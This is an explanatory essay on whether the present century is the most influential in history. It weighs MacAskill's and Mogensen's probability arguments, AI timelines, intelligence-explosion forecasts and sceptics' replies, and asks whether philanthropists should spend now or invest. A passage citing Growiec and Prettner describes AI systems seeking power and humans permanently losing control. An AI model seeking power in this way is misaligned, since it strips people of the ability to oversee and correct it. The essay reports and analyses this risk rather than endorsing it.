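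But Mogensen assumes the 10% chance of extinction for the sake of the example, and the result is proportional to it. With a chance of 1 in 10,000, the same calculation gives about 1 in 77 million. The correction shows that the prior need not be astronomically small for someone who already thinks extinction is fairly likely, but it provides no reason to think extinction is that likely.

### Does MacAskill's version change the subject?

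MacAskill's version of the claim includes only the second row of the table. Mogensen thinks this makes it a different claim from Parfit's. On MacAskill's wording, anyone who knew that we live at the hinge of history would know that humanity will survive for a very long time, and so would have no reason to work on preventing extinction this century. For Parfit, the hinge of history is the time when that work is most urgent. Mogensen suggests requiring only that the expected number of future people be astronomical, which someone who fears an early extinction can accept. His calculation shows that the prior for this revised claim can be much higher.

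Adding past people to the comparison would lower the prior again. At least 100 billion people have lived, so the chance of being among the million most influential people ever is at most 1 in 100,000. Mogensen replies that nobody can send money to the past, so past people matter to the choice between spending and investing only as evidence about future ones. And MacAskill himself believes our time is more influential than any before it, so he can't consistently treat that part of the claim as incredible.

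When Kiely objected in 2019 that MacAskill had left out short futures, MacAskill admitted that his average was wrong. He defended the omission by saying that being the most influential person in a small world matters much less than being the most influential in a large one, so longtermists should ask about the worlds where a vast future is at stake. Kiely answered that a world may be small only because its people failed to prevent a catastrophe. They could have made it large, and money spent in time to prevent the catastrophe might have done an enormous amount of good.

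Kiely's answer is right, but only about catastrophes that people could have prevented. As another commenter observed, centuries in a short future that nobody could have lengthened rank highly among all centuries, but acting in them has little value. The 10% in Mogensen's example could consist of either kind of catastrophe, so we can't use his prior to decide whether to spend now or invest.

MacAskill's calculation is correct for the claim as he words it, but much of the improbability comes from our being early in a vast history, which we already seem to know. If a trillion trillion people will live, the chance of being among the first 100 billion is only 1 in 10 trillion. If the million most influential people are all in that early group, a random member of the group has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being one of them. Multiplying the two gives MacAskill's figure of one in a million trillion.

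One commenter under the 2019 post listed three possible explanations for why we appear to be early and unusually influential: we are extremely lucky, we are not really early, or early people have no special influence. We would not be early if the future were short, or if we were living in a simulation of the past run by a later civilisation. Mogensen's argument from importance supports the short-future explanation.

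Gregory Lewis objected that the practical question is how influential we are compared with people to whom we could pass on resources, perhaps those of the next 1,000 years, not with everyone in the future. MacAskill agrees that, before any evidence, we are much more likely to be the most influential over this shorter period, but he still thinks it unlikely. He adds that even a small chance of keeping an investment going for longer could be very valuable, because it might grow into a large fraction of the world's wealth. The prior for an individual remains low. If 100 billion people live during the next millennium, the chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100,000. But an even prior over the millennium's ten centuries gives ours a 1 in 10 chance of being the most influential, and a Bayes factor of 9 would raise that to a half.

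## Does the evidence about AI show that the present is an exception?

Anyone who starts from MacAskill's prior of 1 in 100 million would need extremely strong evidence. Raising that probability to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million. A trial with a p-value of 0.05 supplies a factor of about 3, so it would take around 15 independent trials, all with positive results. To reach the same 1 in 10, someone who starts from the 1 in 100,000 that MacAskill gave our century in 2019 needs a factor of about 11,000, and someone who starts from Ord's 1 in 20 needs a factor of only about 2.

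MacAskill doubted that the arguments about AI and extinction were anywhere near strong enough to raise the odds that we live at the hinge of history by a factor of 10 million. They were informal, they rested on little data, and few outside critics had examined them closely. He saw no reason to give them much more weight than the result of a single good trial.

### Fishy conclusions

An improbable claim can still be easy to believe. If you shuffle a pack of cards and deal it out, the exact order had a chance of about 1 in 10^68, but you should trust your eyes. If the cards come out in perfect order, from the two of clubs upwards, you should suspect that nobody shuffled them. Shuffling is as likely to produce perfect order as any other order, but perfect order has a rival explanation. Even a one in a million chance that the dealer forgot to shuffle is far larger than 1 in 10^68. MacAskill calls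 a result like this "fishy".

MacAskill thinks the hinge claim is fishy because bad reasoning could easily lead people to it. Events around us are more vivid than those of the distant past or future. People who want more action on extinction risk, including MacAskill himself, also have a motive to find the risk high. People have made similar claims before. Li Si, an adviser to the king who unified China in 221 BC, urged him to act because "This is the one moment in 10,000 ages". The dynasty fell about fifteen years after unification, although the idea of a unified empire lasted for two thousand years.

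In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill estimated that if we live at the hinge of history, we would almost certainly have evidence that seems to show it. If we don't, he put the chance of having such evidence at about 1%, which assumes that only one of the last hundred centuries offered it. He thought 1% was a low estimate, because the rise of the world religions, the Reformation and the world wars could also have seemed like such evidence. The Bayes factor is then at most 100, which raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 to only about 1 in 1,000.

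But this calculation treats all impressive evidence alike. Suppose that civilisation lasts a million centuries, that machines overtake human intelligence in exactly one of them, and that the century when this happens has a 10% chance of being the most influential. People who don't know which century they live in should give theirs a 1 in a million chance of being the most influential. If they learn that machines overtake human intelligence in their century, they should raise that chance to 10%, which implies a Bayes factor of about 110,000. So ordinary facts about where we are in history can supply very large Bayes factors. MacAskill's worry about bad reasoning then applies to the 10% estimate and to our ability to recognise the century when machines overtake us.

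His own posterior in 2019 was between 0.1% and 1%, which he said felt "very made-up and very unstable". Since his prior was 1 in 100,000, he was implicitly giving all the arguments together a Bayes factor of between about 100 and 1,000.

MacAskill also described a stranger version of the objection. Historians study the Industrial Revolution far more than fourth-century Indonesia, and our descendants might likewise run many simulations of the most important period in their past. If you seem to live in that period, you are therefore more likely to be in a simulation. Your future would then probably be short, and extending it might achieve little, because the simulators would run something else afterwards. He was reluctant to rely on this, since it is much more likely that some of the arguments for the hinge claim are weak. The objection also depends on our descendants being able and willing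 to simulate large numbers of conscious people.

### How AI could settle the future

Value lock-in through AI would require people to lose control permanently. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) give two reasons to expect the loss. Companies and governments that leave decisions to AI will be faster and cheaper than those that wait for people, so competition will push everyone to do the same. An AI system could also seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Growiec and Prettner expect the loss to be permanent because AI's abilities would grow so much faster than ours. People would therefore have to get the system's goals right beforehand.

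This would make the years before the handover decisive, whether the outcome was good or bad. But the permanence is inferred from growth rates, and nobody has observed anything like it.

Growiec and Prettner also collect forecasts for AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. In April 2026 the median on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2032, while an earlier survey of AI researchers gave 2047. The 15-year gap matters a great deal to governments, but both dates fall in this century, so it hardly affects the question of which of a million centuries is the most influential.

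### Growth, and life on one planet

MacAskill thinks the best argument for the hinge claim comes from economic growth. The world economy grows by about 3.5% a year. Even at 2% a year, after 10,000 years it would produce 10 billion billion times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth this fast can therefore last only a few thousand years. People are also more likely to discover the critical technologies, such as advanced AI or new weapons, during a period of rapid progress.

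If you think there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of fast growth, you should think there is at least a 10% chance that it falls somewhere in our 10,000 years. But dividing 10% evenly among those 100 centuries gives each only 0.1%. The argument gives no reason to favor this century, let alone this decade, over one in the next few millennia. Fast growth can also reduce influence, because long-term plans are harder to make when technology keeps changing.

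The argument from living on one planet has the same limitation. While we all live on one planet, one disaster could kill everyone, a given sum of money is a larger share of the total than it would be in an interstellar civilisation, and anyone can reach almost anyone else immediately. If people settle other stars, a message to even the nearest one will take over four years. But we may stay on Earth for tens of thousands of years. Settling the solar system would not change much, since light crosses the asteroid belt in about an hour. A second planet also would not offer much protection from a hostile superintelligence.

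In *The Most Important Century*, a 2021 essay series, Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, cited the prospect of advanced AI to narrow the period down. He argued that AI able to automate scientific research could compress the path to a galaxy-wide civilisation into decades. He put the chance of such transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He also argued that our time would be exceptional even on a slower path, because if people took 100,000 years to spread through the galaxy and then lived there for billions of years, we would still be at the very beginning.

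In his last essay, Karnofsky called for vigilance instead of action because he did not know which actions would help. That is a serious gap if the question is how influential the present is, because influence depends on what people know how to do.

### Will later people have more influence?

MacAskill also gives an argument against the hinge claim that does not depend on the prior. People's influence has grown over time, mainly because they know more, and knowledge will probably keep growing. We should therefore expect later people to do more good with a given sum than we can. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that mice grew out of straw, and had no idea how long humanity might last. They would have done better to pass their money on to us. MacAskill thinks the same is true of people in 1920 and 1970, though less clearly. For example, scientists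 developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s.

Mogensen asks whose beliefs determine how much good someone in 1600 could have done in expectation. Some of their options were very valuable according to our beliefs, even though they couldn't have known it. MacAskill's argument works only if their ignorance reduces the good they could have done in expectation, but he says that the relevant probabilities are ours. Mogensen suggests repairing the argument by using their beliefs to work out what they would have chosen if they had tried to do the most good, and then using ours to judge that choice.

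He finds it harder to repair the distinction between spending and investing. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting altruists as investment, but seems to count shaping the values of a religion as direct spending. If investing meant using resources for the sake of the distant future, everything longtermists recommend would be investing, and they would have no choice to make between the two. The definition matters because people in the past shaped everything that came later, so they can have had less influence than we do only if much of that shaping doesn't count.

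This may also be the wrong trend to look at. Suppose that spending and investing have always done the same amount of good in expectation, and that this amount has risen steadily. We would naturally infer that they are equally good today, even though later spending will achieve more than ours.

MacAskill's comparison with 1600 is still fairly convincing. The larger problem is that greater knowledge helps later people only if the important decisions are still open when they arrive. If AI settles those decisions by 2050, people in 2200 won't get to make them, however wise they are.

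### MacAskill's change of view

By February 2025 MacAskill had moved his research to AI. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he now took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. His earlier scepticism had relied on the outside view, which judges a case by the record of similar cases. He had since been informally comparing the outside view's predictions with those of the inside view, which reasons from the mechanisms at work.

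He thought the inside view had consistently done better. In early 2020, people who took the exponential growth of COVID seriously could see that it would transform daily life, although the usual course of events suggested otherwise. He thought inside-view forecasters had also made better predictions about vaccines, solar power and the gains from training AI with more computing power. Some had made a lot of money by betting on their views.

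This evidence is useful but weaker than a proper test, because MacAskill admitted that he kept no formal score, and he may remember his friends' successes better than their failures. He also said that superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events, do not share many of his present views. That should count for a good deal, since he is appealing to track records.

MacAskill's other reasons are more specific to AI. By 2025 models were doing fairly well on tests of machine-learning research, so it seemed possible that AI would soon automate the work of improving AI. Investment was also growing at a rate that could not continue. If spending on AI rises from 0.1% of the world economy to 10%, it grows a hundredfold, but it can't do so again by taking a larger share of the economy. He therefore expects unusually fast progress over the next five to ten years. This argument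 applies specifically to our decade, unlike the one from economic growth.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, estimates that the number of AI systems companies could run at a given level of ability was growing about 25-fold a year, because efficiency was rising tenfold and available computing power 2.5-fold. Human research effort was growing by about 4% a year. If AI research effort came to equal human research effort and these rates continued, the total would grow about 13-fold in the following year. The paper concludes that AI would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

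They illustrate the danger by imagining the last century compressed into a decade. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and the bombing of Hiroshima would have come three months after the Manhattan Project began. People and institutions would have had a tenth of the time to make their decisions.

### What the sceptics dispute

The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised the singularity hypothesis, which he defines as the claim that the intelligence of AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it is far beyond ours. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he argues that ideas get harder to find. For example, doubling the density of computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He also argues that one slow step can hold up the rest. If AI made nine-tenths of research instantaneous but the last tenth still took as long as before,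 research would go only ten times faster, so a decade could produce at most a century's worth of research at the old pace.

Thorstad told the podcast Into AI Safety in October 2025 that some defenders had retreated to a "weak" hypothesis that AI improves without accelerating or going far beyond human ability. He considers this a different claim that needs its own arguments. But he had some sympathy with people who said there were now better-supported reasons to worry about AI that did not involve an intelligence explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast also assumes less than the hypothesis he attacks, because it requires only a few years of very fast growth.

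His criticism of the time of perils, in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), applies even if AI is dangerous. Suppose that each century we survive has value *v* and that the risk of extinction is *r* in every century. The expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If we reduce this century's risk by a fraction *f*, we add

*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

So removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century of value, however high the risk is. The value is astronomical only if the risk soon falls to a very low level and stays there, and Thorstad finds the arguments for expecting this weak. A superintelligence that protected us from every other danger would lower the risk, but anyone who expects one is assuming that the transition goes well and that its effects last.

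The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, doubts that AI can keep improving itself without people. He accepts that some systems improve parts of themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes, and AlphaEvolve has improved algorithms used to train the language model it is built on. He compares this to making the chemical components of a cell, which is much easier than making a living cell. He expects improvements that need fundamentally new ideas to remain human work for the foreseeable future.

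Klainerman's doubts follow two reports of AI progress in mathematics. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that as many as 10,000 AI agents working together had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. On 6 October it released hundreds of AI-generated manuscripts reporting advances in many areas of mathematics. Klainerman is right that none of this demonstrates a self-sustaining process. But AI could speed up research enormously while people still chose its direction, so much of MacAskill and Moorhouse's case is unaffected by his objection.

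Ord's doubts are more about timing. He told Wiblin in July 2026 that a superintelligence, when first deployed, might be like a brilliant graduate with no experience of any job. He thought it could need between six months and 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job. This would delay the transformation, but probably by less than a century.

### Who can influence what happens?

AI could transform the world soon without giving people alive today the most influence over the future, because they might not know what would help or might have no access to the decisions. In February 2026 MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that a handful of people at AI companies were deciding the character of systems that could one day do most of the world's work and advise heads of state. If he is right, those people may be extremely influential, but it doesn't follow that a typical voter or donor is.

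In the same interview, which Wiblin also summarised, MacAskill warned against making today's best guesses about a good future permanent. He would rather reach what he calls viatopia, a state from which society can steer itself towards something better. This approach keeps part of his inductive argument, since it leaves the hardest questions to people who will know more. It also gives people now the important task of making sure their successors still have a choice.

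AI poses a more serious problem for the case for investing over 200 years. At 5% a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years but only about 2.7-fold in 20. If there were also a 5% chance each year that AI would make the money useless, its expected value after 200 years would be about 60% of the original sum. Ord's median of 2038 for transformative AI corresponds to a constant chance of nearly 6% a year. But his forecast is much more spread out than that, and transformative AI might not make money useless.

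An intelligence explosion might even make money more useful. In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, July 2026), MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson discuss returns of 10 to 100 times for donors who invest with transformative AI in mind. They make a case for spending most of the money during the explosion, when it could buy huge amounts of AI research on problems such as defence against biological weapons. MacAskill worries that spending well may depend on experience that AI can't speed up. The case for waiting is also much weaker for small donors.

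MacAskill estimates that a large donor might give away 5% of their present budget before the end of 2029, according to Manifund's August reply, *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. Manifund, which funds charitable projects, recommends 30–50%. It expects charitable funding to grow faster than AI investments, because many future donors already hold those investments. If so, a dollar given now would be a larger share of charitable funding than the same dollar invested and given later.
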